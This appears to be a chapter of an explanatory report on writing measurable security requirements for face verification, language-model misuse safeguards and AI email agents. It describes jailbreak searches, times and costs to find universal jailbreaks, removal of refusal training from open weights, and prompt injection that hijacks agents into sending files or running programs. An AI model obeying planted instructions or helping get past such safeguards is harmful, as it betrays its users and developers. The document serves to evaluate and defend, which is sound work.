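In all these tests, the laboratory shows the fake to a camera. In an injection attack, the attacker instead feeds an image or video directly into the software so that it appears to come from the camera. Version 4.1 requires face verification suppliers to document their protections against injection attacks, and the laboratory checks the documents. Haider points out in *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?* that FIDO does not require a laboratory to try any of these attacks. He works for a verification firm, but the requirements support his point.

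Chris Allgrove, chief technology officer of the testing laboratory Ingenium, considers injection the greater threat. He calls defences against fakes shown to a camera "fairly mature" but says injection attacks are spreading quickly because attackers can carry them out at scale (Biometric Update, *Fraud, evolved*, 2026). His laboratory sells tests for both kinds of attack. Schuckers (2025) calls the detection of fakes at the camera "still not a solved problem", though the two experts may have different fakes in mind. A bank still has to deal with both attacks, because passing a test for one does not show resistance to the other.

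Detecting computer-generated faces will not stop injection on its own. Biometric Update's *Persona earns High-level IAD certification under European biometric standard* describes research by Persona, an identity verification company, and the University at Buffalo that found injected video is more likely to show a real face than a generated one. Software therefore also needs evidence that the video is live and comes from the device's own camera. One defence displays random shapes on the phone's screen and checks that their reflections appear in the user's eyes in the right order. An attacker who doesn't know the order cannot prepare a video in advance.

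CEN, the European standards body, published a specification for testing defences against injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, in late 2024, and laboratories now use it to certify products at different levels of assurance. European rules for trust services require the High level for their stricter form of identity checking. For Persona's High-level certificate, the laboratory used at least 15 types of injected material and at least three delivery methods, and also checked that real users could still get through.

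The published results cover both resistance to attack and everyday error, as FIDO's do. Biometric Update's *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* reports a test at the Substantial level, which is below High, with 900 attempts and ten types of injected material. No attack succeeded, and the software wrongly rejected two of 300 genuine attempts, or 0.67%. If all 900 attempts were attacks, spread evenly over the types, each type had 90. At 95% confidence, the true success rate for any one type could then be up to 3.3%, and the true false rejection rate could be up to about 2.1%. In a High-level test, Innovatrics' software for Apple's iOS let no attacks through and wrongly rejected 1.3% of genuine attempts, according to Biometric Update's *Innovatrics biometric IAD certified by CLR Labs for High level protection*.

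These certificates apply to particular platforms. Persona's is for Android and Innovatrics' is for iOS, while Idemia's software ran on Android and macOS. A bank that lets customers use any device cannot rely on a result from only one platform.

An international standard for injection tests, ISO/IEC 25456, is still in development and builds on the European specification. In 2026, Allgrove expected it to take almost two more years to mature. The British government is preparing guidance on such tests for its digital identity framework.

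Even a good standard covers only the attacks its writers know about, so some suppliers also commission open-ended tests. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics strengthens biometric defenses with PAD, injection attack validation* describes a test in which the security firm Citadelo spent 16 days trying to get injected video past Innovatrics' software. The companies say every attempt failed. Citadelo could devise attacks that weren't on any list, but it had no access to the source code or internal documents, so an attacker with inside knowledge might do better.

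New fakes create a similar problem for certificates. iProov's certificate runs until January 2028, but the tests behind it covered only the fakes the laboratory had at the time. FIDO expects to move types of fake between levels of effort as knowledge of how to make them spreads. A deepfake too advanced for the test today may be easy to make before a certificate expires. A buyer could ask the supplier to repeat the attack test every year with types of fake the laboratory had not used before, under the same 7% limit.

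FIDO's face certificate also does not cover whether the identity document is genuine, which falls under a separate FIDO programme. If an impostor puts their own photograph on a forged document, the face software can work perfectly and still accept them. The US Department of Homeland Security tested document checks in the second phase of its Remote Identity Validation Rally. Results for the seven suppliers, chosen as the state of the art, ranged from qualified success to "abysmal failure", according to Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attacks, AI-powered fake IDs move the fraud prevention goalposts*.

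A government trial of this kind can also make poor results public. FIDO's laboratories send their reports only to the supplier and FIDO, and only the supplier may share them. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a certificate whether the product passed on the first try.

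## Language models: how much effort must misuse cost?

A language model that helps a student understand how a virus spreads could also help someone start an epidemic. Developers therefore add misuse safeguards. They filter the model's inputs and outputs, ban suspicious users, and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. People who want dangerous answers look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get past these safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests, so whoever has one can use the model almost as if it had no safeguards.

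By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. All of those systems would fail a requirement that nobody ever get past the safeguards. Testers instead measure how much time or money it takes to find a jailbreak. FIDO's laboratories grade fakes by the attacker's effort before they test a product, whereas with language models the effort is the result of the test, and the requirement sets a minimum for it.

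### From a usage rule to a requirement

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in 2025, recommends five steps to developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful answers, some keep attackers from using the system at all, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
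3. Gather evidence that they work, for example from a red team, a group of people who attack the system with the developer's permission.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and preferably let outsiders review the reasoning.

Developers can often derive the requirement from rules they already have. In UK AISI's example, a usage policy forbids people from using the model to carry out malicious cyber attacks, and the matching requirement is that the safeguards must prevent them from doing so. This makes the developer responsible for the outcome, because a successful attack counts as a failure of the safeguards as well as a breach of the policy.

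That requirement is still absolute, and it does not describe the attackers. With invented numbers, a complete version might read:

> The safeguards shall hinder malicious cyber attacks by people who have no training in computer security and less than $30,000 to spend. At most one in ten such people shall be able to get useful answers to more than 20 of a fixed set of 200 attack-related requests within four weeks of full-time work. The supplier shall show this with 95% confidence. The safeguards meet this requirement if none of 29 paid testers, each at least as skilled as these people, succeeds within the four weeks. The safeguards shall also wrongly refuse at most one in 1,000 legitimate requests about computer security.

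The number of testers follows from the same arithmetic as the 299 road signs, but the four weeks and the "one in ten" still need a justification. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* discusses which thresholds on such measurements would correspond to a given level of risk. It summarises an answer from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, some of whom work at UK AISI.

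### An example safety case

Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer sets a threshold, T, for the expected harm, measured for instance in deaths or financial damage per year. The safety case has to show that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds less expected harm than T.

The attacker is a novice, a person acting alone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt means spending more than two weeks on one particular route to harm. The developer must also argue, from tests of the model's abilities, that helping novices along this route is the only way the assistant could raise the risk above T. If the assistant could also give substantial help to a well-funded group, the argument would fail, however well the safeguards worked against novices.

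Experts on the threat compile requests that a novice would make while attempting the misuse, and members of a red team try to get the assistant to answer them. The testers can word the requests however they like and start with the easiest. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve relating the time spent on evasion to the number of requests fulfilled. The developer combines the curves and extrapolates them.

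Account bans and identity checks need special treatment. Repeated bans would leave testers less time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer lets them keep their accounts and adds time to their scores for each ban they would have received. A different red team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks, and experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that testers cannot try.

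The other is patching, in which the imaginary developer retrains the safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A novice who can use only three answers a day would get few answers from a jailbreak before it stopped working, but a tester could use it on the whole set of requests at once. During the test, the developer therefore patches after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

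### From time to harm

To find out whether the effort is high enough, the developer estimates the yearly risk with and without the assistant. Let a be the expected number of attempts a year, D the average harm from a successful attempt, and f(t) the distribution of the time people put in. If p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, the risk is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates R once with p_none, the chances of success without any assistant, and once with p_post, the chances with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the added risk. (In the paper, the formula for the first case contains the curve for the unprotected assistant, evidently by mistake.)

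Experts estimate a, D, f and p_none. They use tests of the model's abilities to estimate p_pre, the chances of success with an unprotected assistant. The red team's results then turn p_pre into p_post:

p_post( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_pre( r/Q ).

Q is the number of requests a novice makes per week without safeguards, so r requests take r/Q weeks. E(r) is the extra time it takes to get those requests past the safeguards. If getting four weeks' worth of requests past the safeguards takes another four weeks, a novice is as likely to succeed after eight weeks as they would be after four weeks without safeguards.

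The numbers in this example are invented. A hundred people a year make an attempt, and the safeguards double the time each request takes.

| Length of attempt | Attempts a year | Chance of success with no assistant | With an unprotected assistant | With the safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 70 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 8 weeks | 20 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 16 weeks | 10 | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
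| Expected successes a year | | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The unprotected assistant adds 0.60 successful attacks a year, and the safeguarded one adds 0.05. If the developer sets T at the harm from one extra attack every ten years, or 0.1 a year, it can release the assistant with the safeguards but not without them.

The risk depends on the shape of the curve as well as the total time spent on evasion. Suppose a novice instead needs four weeks to find a universal jailbreak and can then use the assistant without restriction. For someone who gives up after eight weeks, this is no different from safeguards that double the time. But someone who continues for 16 weeks now gets 12 weeks of unrestricted use instead of eight. If the chance of success after 12 weeks with an unprotected assistant is 2.5%, the added risk is 0.20 attacks a year, twice the limit. A report that gives only the time to the first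 universal jailbreak therefore omits information the developer needs.

The conversion formula also needs a correction. If the safeguards quadrupled the time, the formula would give only 0.01 successes a year, fewer than the 0.07 with no assistant. But a novice who gets nowhere with the assistant can carry on without it, so safeguards cannot reduce the chance of success below what it would be with no assistant. The developer should therefore use the higher of the two chances, with the safeguarded assistant or with none.

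### Expert guesses and paid testers

Several of the inputs are guesses about events that have rarely or never happened. In the example, if there were 200 attempts a year instead of 100, the added risk would reach the limit. All of the added risk comes from the ten people who persist for 16 weeks. If there were 25 of them, the added risk would rise to 0.125 and the assistant would fail. Experts probably could not estimate either number to within a factor of two.

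Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally more helpful than no model. They suggest using pessimistic values where the experts are unsure, but warn that too much pessimism would be "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly. The model is probably most useful for finding out which guesses matter. In the example, a developer would learn to test what happens to persistent attackers over several months, because people who give up after four weeks add nothing to the risk.

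Another assumption of the model is that an assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. An assistant that made an attack look easy might also encourage more people to try, which would raise a. The assumption that a novice gains nothing from more than a fixed number of answers a day can instead overstate the risk, because developers can set that number high.

The red team's results indicate what novices could do only if its members are at least as capable as novices and try at least as hard. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring people with a record of evading safeguards and paying contractors a bonus for increasing the estimated risk. Nobody on the team should own shares in the developer, since a successful jailbreak could delay a product. Testers should be able to use everything a novice could, including jailbreaks sold on black markets.

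Another choice is whether to tell testers the correct answers. A real novice doesn't know the correct answer and loses time by acting on a wrong one. A tester who knows the answer can recognise mistakes at once, which makes the test harder for the safeguards to pass. In the safety case, testers don't know the answers but may submit up to once every five minutes without penalty. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used this approach in a bounty programme that paid outsiders for getting past its safeguards.

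A skilled red team is still much smaller than the public. Suppose one person in 1,000 would find a universal jailbreak within a month. A team of 29 people with the same chance would miss it 97% of the time, but at least one of 10,000 users would almost certainly find it. Skill helps the team only if it raises each tester's chance enough to make up for the team's smaller size.

### When one discovery spreads

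Calculating each person's effort separately makes sense only while people have to find their own jailbreaks. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, evasion takes almost no effort for anyone who reads about it. In the worked example, the added risk would eventually rise from 0.05 to 0.60 attacks a year, six times the limit, even though the red team's measurements were correct when it made them.

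Clymer and colleagues' developer therefore adopts three policies:

- Before release, it tests the model and its safeguards, and releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T.
- During deployment, the red team continues to search for jailbreaks, for months if necessary, and monitors what is circulating online.
- If an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed T, the developer corrects this within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

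To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. The risk rises gradually because novices need time to use the answers. With their example values, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold. The month is an arbitrary choice, and a developer would have to run the simulation for its own threat.

The month begins when the developer learns of the problem. If people shared a jailbreak privately for ten weeks before the developer found out, a correction one month later would come after about 14 weeks, which is too late in this simulation. The simulation also assumes that news of a jailbreak does not prompt more people to make an attempt.

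The method does not work well for attacks that need only a few answers or a few days. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave fast threats as an open question. This limitation could exclude much of the misuse in computer security, where an attacker may be able to use a working program on the day they get it. For such threats, the developer would need safeguards that hold from the start or another way to reduce the harm. UK AISI suggests strengthening critical infrastructure, which makes attacks less likely to succeed or less damaging when they do, even if the model helps the attacker.

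### What companies promise

A company following this method would first have to choose T. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for such thresholds in the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies, the documents in which companies explain how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. None of the 12 expresses the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

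The targets for safeguards are also stated in words rather than numbers. Under Anthropic's framework, attackers with realistic access and resources should be "highly unlikely" to consistently obtain information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's targets are withstanding jailbreaks, detecting harmful use, and limiting some access to trusted users. Meta's framework refers to reducing risk to "moderate levels" without defining them. Two testers could easily disagree about whether a result of seven hours meets any of these targets.

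Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is a measurable threshold for safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. No company scored above 10% on this criterion, the score for barely acknowledging the idea. None scored above 25% for showing that its safeguards meet its own thresholds. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

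The wording of a target can have legal consequences. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation, and a court would struggle to judge whether a developer had met a target such as "moderate levels". OpenAI and Anthropic also allow themselves to consider competitors' practices when judging whether their safeguards are adequate, so a company could lower its target because another company had released a less protected model.

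These scores are based on the text of the frameworks, so a company may have stricter numerical targets that it has not published. Scoring a text from 0% to 100% also involves judgement. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, one of the 12 assessed. In February 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its framework, replacing the one they assessed.

### What OpenAI measures

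Companies publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's automatic search for universal jailbreaks used as much computing as one A100, a processor widely used for AI, could do in more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years. OpenAI also used human experts and outside testers. The computing time shows how hard OpenAI searched, but it can't be converted into the effort a novice would need, which depends on what the search found and how well the repairs worked.

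OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two kinds of jailbreak test. One uses a fixed set of attacks that automated attackers developed against earlier models. In the other, the attacker adapts to the model's answers during a conversation. When an attacker gets n attempts, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in all n. This is stricter than averaging over attempts and closer to what matters to an attacker, who may need only one useful answer.

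Astra did better than its predecessors on both. In a separate announcement, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests on computer security, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship model. The share that got past the model fell from 41% to 8.5%.

Comparisons of this kind can overstate the new model's improvement. OpenAI warns that older models do badly on the fixed set partly because the attackers designed it to defeat them. As with image classifiers, withstanding an attack built for another system is weak evidence of robustness. OpenAI reduces the problem by generating half the fixed attacks with an attacker it had not used in Astra's training, and the adaptive attackers were also new to the model. That makes the improvement more credible, though OpenAI designed both the attackers and the defence.

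These tests also cover only the model, without the filters and monitoring that protect it in public use. The complete product would probably be harder for an outsider to break, but the tests do not measure by how much. OpenAI compares Astra's results with those of earlier models rather than with a limit set in advance, so a reader learns that the model has improved but not whether 91.5% is enough.

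OpenAI estimates the failure rate in ordinary use separately. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it replaced the last answer in past conversations with one from the new model, and predicted that about 8.6 answers in 100,000 would break its policy on harassment. Few people in ordinary conversations are trying to get past the safeguards, so this rate could stay the same after someone published a universal jailbreak, if only a handful of people used it.

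### How long outside testers needed

UK AISI tests complete products, including their filters, and measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, estimates the cost in dollars. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into components, recombined them automatically, and tried several hundred thousand prompts on four models. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The accompanying technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the costs for the two weaker models.

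| Tester | System and kind of misuse | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Unnamed system, biological | 10 minutes |
| UK AISI | Unnamed system released six months later, biological | Over 7 hours |
| UK AISI | GPT-5.5, cyber attacks | 6 hours |
| FAR.AI | Grok 4.5, all subjects tested | $58 |
| FAR.AI | Gemini 3.1 Pro, all subjects tested | $278 |
| FAR.AI | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all subjects tested | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

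UK AISI attributes the increase from ten minutes to seven hours, a factor of about 40, to additional layers of safeguards. The testers broke the earlier system with a publicly known weakness, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one. The figure for GPT-5.5, about six hours, comes from 2026, and The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, gives the same figure. The six-hour and seven-hour tests covered different kinds of misuse, so the lower figure doesn't show that safeguards have become weaker.

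The effort needed to misuse a single model varies widely with the kind of misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. UK AISI suggests that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to protect, and that some filters cover only one subject. A single figure for a whole model can therefore mislead, just as FIDO's average over types of fake can, so a requirement needs a separate minimum for each kind of misuse.

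More capable models are not reliably better protected. In data from a public competition, UK AISI found almost no correlation between a model's score on difficult science questions and its resistance to attack. It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them.

The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak is hard to convert into the time a novice would need. UK AISI expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours, but does not say how much longer. If the factor were 20, the novice would need 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks. In the worked example, the added risk was still twice the limit when a universal jailbreak took four weeks. A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours could therefore be too easy even if novices are much slower, unless the developer discovers and patches it quickly.

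FAR.AI's costs have a similar gap, because they are for a low-effort search by an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. For some models, a skilled attacker who learned from earlier results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 for the strongest models is less than half of the $30,000 budget that Clymer and colleagues give their novice, so the result does not show that such a person would fail. Almost anyone could afford to jailbreak the two weakest models.

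FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard, a list of attacks that an advanced model should withstand. The list gives testers a target that does not depend on the developer, which most companies' frameworks do not provide. The standard draws only on defences that other developers already use, so it shows what is achievable, but not how much effort misuse must take to keep the risk below a given T. FAR.AI says that meeting the standard does not make a model secure.

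Attackers can also choose among models. If one assistant costs $14,000 to break and an equally capable one costs $58, the stronger safeguards mainly change which assistant the attacker uses. Stronger safeguards may still be worthwhile if the model they protect is more capable. UK AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay the spread of a dangerous ability and give others time to prepare. That would support requiring a minimum effort for misuse, even though determined attackers eventually succeed.

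### Refusing legitimate requests

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues limits only the added risk, so the requirement also needs a limit on wrongful refusals, like FIDO's limit on rejected customers.

Even a low rate of wrongful refusals can affect many requests, because most people who ask about dangerous subjects have good reasons. Suppose that users send a million requests about computer security and 100 of them are malicious. If the safeguards wrongly refuse one legitimate request in 1,000, they refuse about 1,000 legitimate requests to stop at most 100 malicious ones.

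OpenAI says that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models, and admits that this can inconvenience harmless users. People whose request is blocked can easily retry it on a less capable model. This is less disruptive than a flat refusal, but a security engineer may need the stronger model to find a flaw before an attacker does. OpenAI also gives vetted defenders access to capabilities it withholds from the public. The requirement therefore has to specify a blocking rate for each group and include the vetting among the safeguards to be tested, since an attacker could try to pass as a defender.

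OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely to harmful requests than its earlier models did and refuses fewer harmless ones. If that holds in public use, developers do not always have to give up usefulness to gain safety. But OpenAI made the comparison on its own test conversations, and a hospital or security firm would want to know the error rates for its own kind of work. Astra also refuses more readily when OpenAI has flagged an account as high-risk, so an average over all users could hide a high rate of wrongful refusals among people flagged by mistake.

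### Testing again after release

A test result applies only to the safeguards that were tested. According to The Decoder, OpenAI made several updates after UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to a version that OpenAI has since changed, and there is no public, independent figure for the final one. A requirement could prevent this by making the developer repeat the test after every major change to the safeguards and let testers try new attacks.

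Developers have begun to test continuously. UK AISI started testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and OpenAI describes this as an ongoing collaboration not tied to a single launch. UK AISI says joint work of this kind with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. OpenAI also runs automated attacks on GPT-5.6 throughout its deployment. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, repairs the safeguards and tests them again. For Astra, it checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds still fail.

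This resembles Clymer and colleagues' second policy. Their third policy also requires a threshold and a deadline. Stelling and colleagues' findings suggest that companies have not published measurable thresholds. Without a measurable threshold, a company that discovers a new jailbreak has to decide under commercial pressure whether the jailbreak is serious enough to justify restricting access.

Retesting helps only if the developer can still change the system. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run a copy and switch off the filters. UK AISI notes that people can easily undo the model's training to refuse, and that the developer cannot patch the copies. Davies estimates that such models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Because the developer cannot make the one-month correction, it would have to show before release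 that the risk stays below T even if every safeguard fails.

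## AI agents: hostile instructions and repeated attempts

A user who jailbreaks a model attacks it through an account that the developer can watch and ban. AI agents, which are language models that can also take actions such as sending email or opening files, must also withstand attacks from people without accounts. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a message or web page that the agent will read while working for an honest user. If the agent carries out those instructions, the attacker has hijacked it, and the user may not notice.

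*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces agent hijacking to the way developers build agents. Developers usually give the model their trusted instructions and outside text, such as a stranger's email, as a single input with no clear separation between them.

### A requirement for an email agent

Suppose a company wants to give each employee an agent that sorts and answers email. With invented numbers, its requirement might read:

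> A message, attachment or web page from anyone other than the employee shall not cause the agent to send files or login codes to people she has not approved, email links to her contacts, delete her files or run a program. The attacker knows which model and safeguards the agent uses and can send each employee up to 100 messages a month, but cannot change her requests or the agent's software. Under these conditions, the agent shall take a forbidden action for at most 1% of employees within the month. It shall complete at least 90% of ordinary requests, both with and without hostile messages in the mailbox. The supplier shall show with 95% confidence that the agent meets each of these limits. The agent passes if an attack team causes no forbidden action in 299 simulated mailboxes, each with a month of requests and 100 hostile messages, and if the agent completes at least 279 of 299 ordinary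 requests with hostile messages and at least 279 of 299 without them.

The forbidden actions resemble those in CAISI's tests. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test from ETH Zurich that simulates four settings, including an office and a bank. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task, but the data it must read contains an attacker's instructions to do a different one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. CAISI added other malicious tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing a link to everyone the user is due to meet.

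CAISI examined five of the attacker's tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files and then demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by task. Stealing the files rarely worked, while running a malicious program often did and could enable further attacks. An average can hide such a weakness, as it can with FIDO's types of fake, so under the company's requirement a mailbox fails if any forbidden action occurs in it.

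Like FIDO's limit on rejected customers, the minimum for ordinary requests rules out an agent that is secure only because it ignores incoming mail. Some defences come close to making an agent do this. PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards any document it flags, along with the information the agent needed. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that, in a test, an agent protected by PromptGuard finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks under one kind of attack.

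### One attempt or a hundred

If an attempt has a chance s of succeeding on a particular task, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If s is 1% for every task, an attacker who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once about 63% of the time. But, as with image classifiers, the same average could come from an attack that always succeeds on one task in a hundred and never on the rest. The overall success rate then stays at 1% however many times the attacker tries each task.

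A 1% success rate can mean that every attempt has a 1% chance of success, or that attempts always succeed on 1% of tasks and never on the rest. A tester who makes one attempt on each of 10,000 tasks will see about 100 successes in both cases and cannot tell them apart. The tester should instead make 100 attempts on each of 100 tasks, resetting the agent to the same starting state before each attempt, and record the results by task. There will still be about 100 successes, but they will be spread over about 63 tasks in the first case and fall on about one task in the second.

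The tester also has to decide what counts as another attempt. Repeating the same message measures how much the agent's behaviour varies by chance, while sending different messages measures what the attacker gains from having several ideas. A test can include both if the report keeps the results separate.

Concentrated failures are better for a company that can find the vulnerable task and fix it, but they offer less reassurance against a patient attacker, whose 100 messages over a month will meet many different tasks. If each message meets a task drawn at random, and one task in a hundred always fails, the chance that at least one message meets a vulnerable task is again 63%. The email requirement therefore counts mailboxes over a month instead of single tasks. To keep hijacks to 1% of mailboxes, the agent could follow only about one hostile message in 10,000, whether its failures were spread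 out or concentrated.

### Measured rates

Most published results lie between the two extremes. The table compares them with the rates we would expect if attempts were independent and every scenario were equally vulnerable. The first row is from CAISI. The other rows cover Anthropic's Claude models and come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Much of the testing used attacks from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public attack competitions.

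| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent and equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 80% within 25 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
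| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The attack success rate rose with repeated attempts in every row, but less than the formula predicts, which suggests that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. For Opus 4.5, the single-attempt rate alone is consistent with anything from 4.7% to 99% over 100 attempts, so the supplier has to measure the rate at the number of attempts specified in the requirement.

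Anthropic's results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. In a coding environment, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts, but when it operated a computer through the screen, attackers still got through 57.1% of the time with safeguards. Three months later, an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards, according to VentureBeat. The attacker or the coding environment may have changed between the two tests, so the newer model is not necessarily weaker.

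The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that the same attackers would succeed in at most 2.3% of similar scenarios. This is a strong result, but it isn't enough to show that the success rate is at most 1%, and it covers only Anthropic's own software.

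Gray Swan now publishes its own comparison of models from different developers, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the results for late 2026. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, with Anthropic's models close behind Google's. The 15 attacks differ from one another, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, whereas CAISI ran each of its attacks 25 times. Gemini's 2.3% also may not be comparable with Opus 5's earlier 2.0%, because Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* refers to a version 2.0 of the injection benchmark.

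Public competitions provide attacks that a small team might not think of. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and caused more than 62,000 violations of the models' rules. Planted instructions worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed by the user. Among attacks meant to make the model take a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

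As with SMIRK's false alarms, the attack success rate depends on the denominator. Dividing 62,000 violations by 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%, but the published overall success rate is 12.7%, so the two figures are evidently based on different counts. When the researchers allowed ten queries on a subset of the challenge, attackers could produce nearly 100% of the forbidden behaviours in most models.

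A later competition led to similar conclusions about 13 newer models. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack them, and at least one attack succeeded against each model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The number of successful attacks varied sharply between models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but seldom the other way round. A strong new model's resistance to attacks that worked on weaker models is therefore poor evidence that it is secure.

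In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, the success rate of attempts ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models. Gray Swan's contests collect jailbreaks as well as injections, so these rates do not measure prompt injection alone.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed test set uses the same planted messages on every agent, which makes comparison easy but tends to overstate protection. CAISI measured the difference with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model on a random selection of office tasks and tried them on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

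The attacks' success on held-back tasks shows that the testers had found a weakness in the agent itself, not just messages that suited a few scenarios. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings. Models have improved since then, so the 81% figure is no guide to current agents, but the gap between fixed and adaptive tests has persisted. For example, *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 study, tested 12 published defences, and none withstood adaptive attackers.

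*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low attack success rates on fixed tests had rates of up to 50% against attackers who revised their messages after seeing how the agent responded. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the fixed tests used 420 cases and the adaptive ones used only 40 that the researchers knew to be vulnerable. A 50% rate on those 40 means 20 successful attacks, which would be about 5% of the full 420 if the attacks had failed in all the other cases. The true adaptive rate is probably higher than 5%. A requirement should specify that both kinds of attack be tested on the same random sample of cases.

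A low attack success rate on a fixed test can also have nothing to do with the defence. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defence, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have appeared to work. Testers should therefore run the attacks on the undefended agent first, much as FIDO's laboratories check that a fake face can fool another system before using it in a test.

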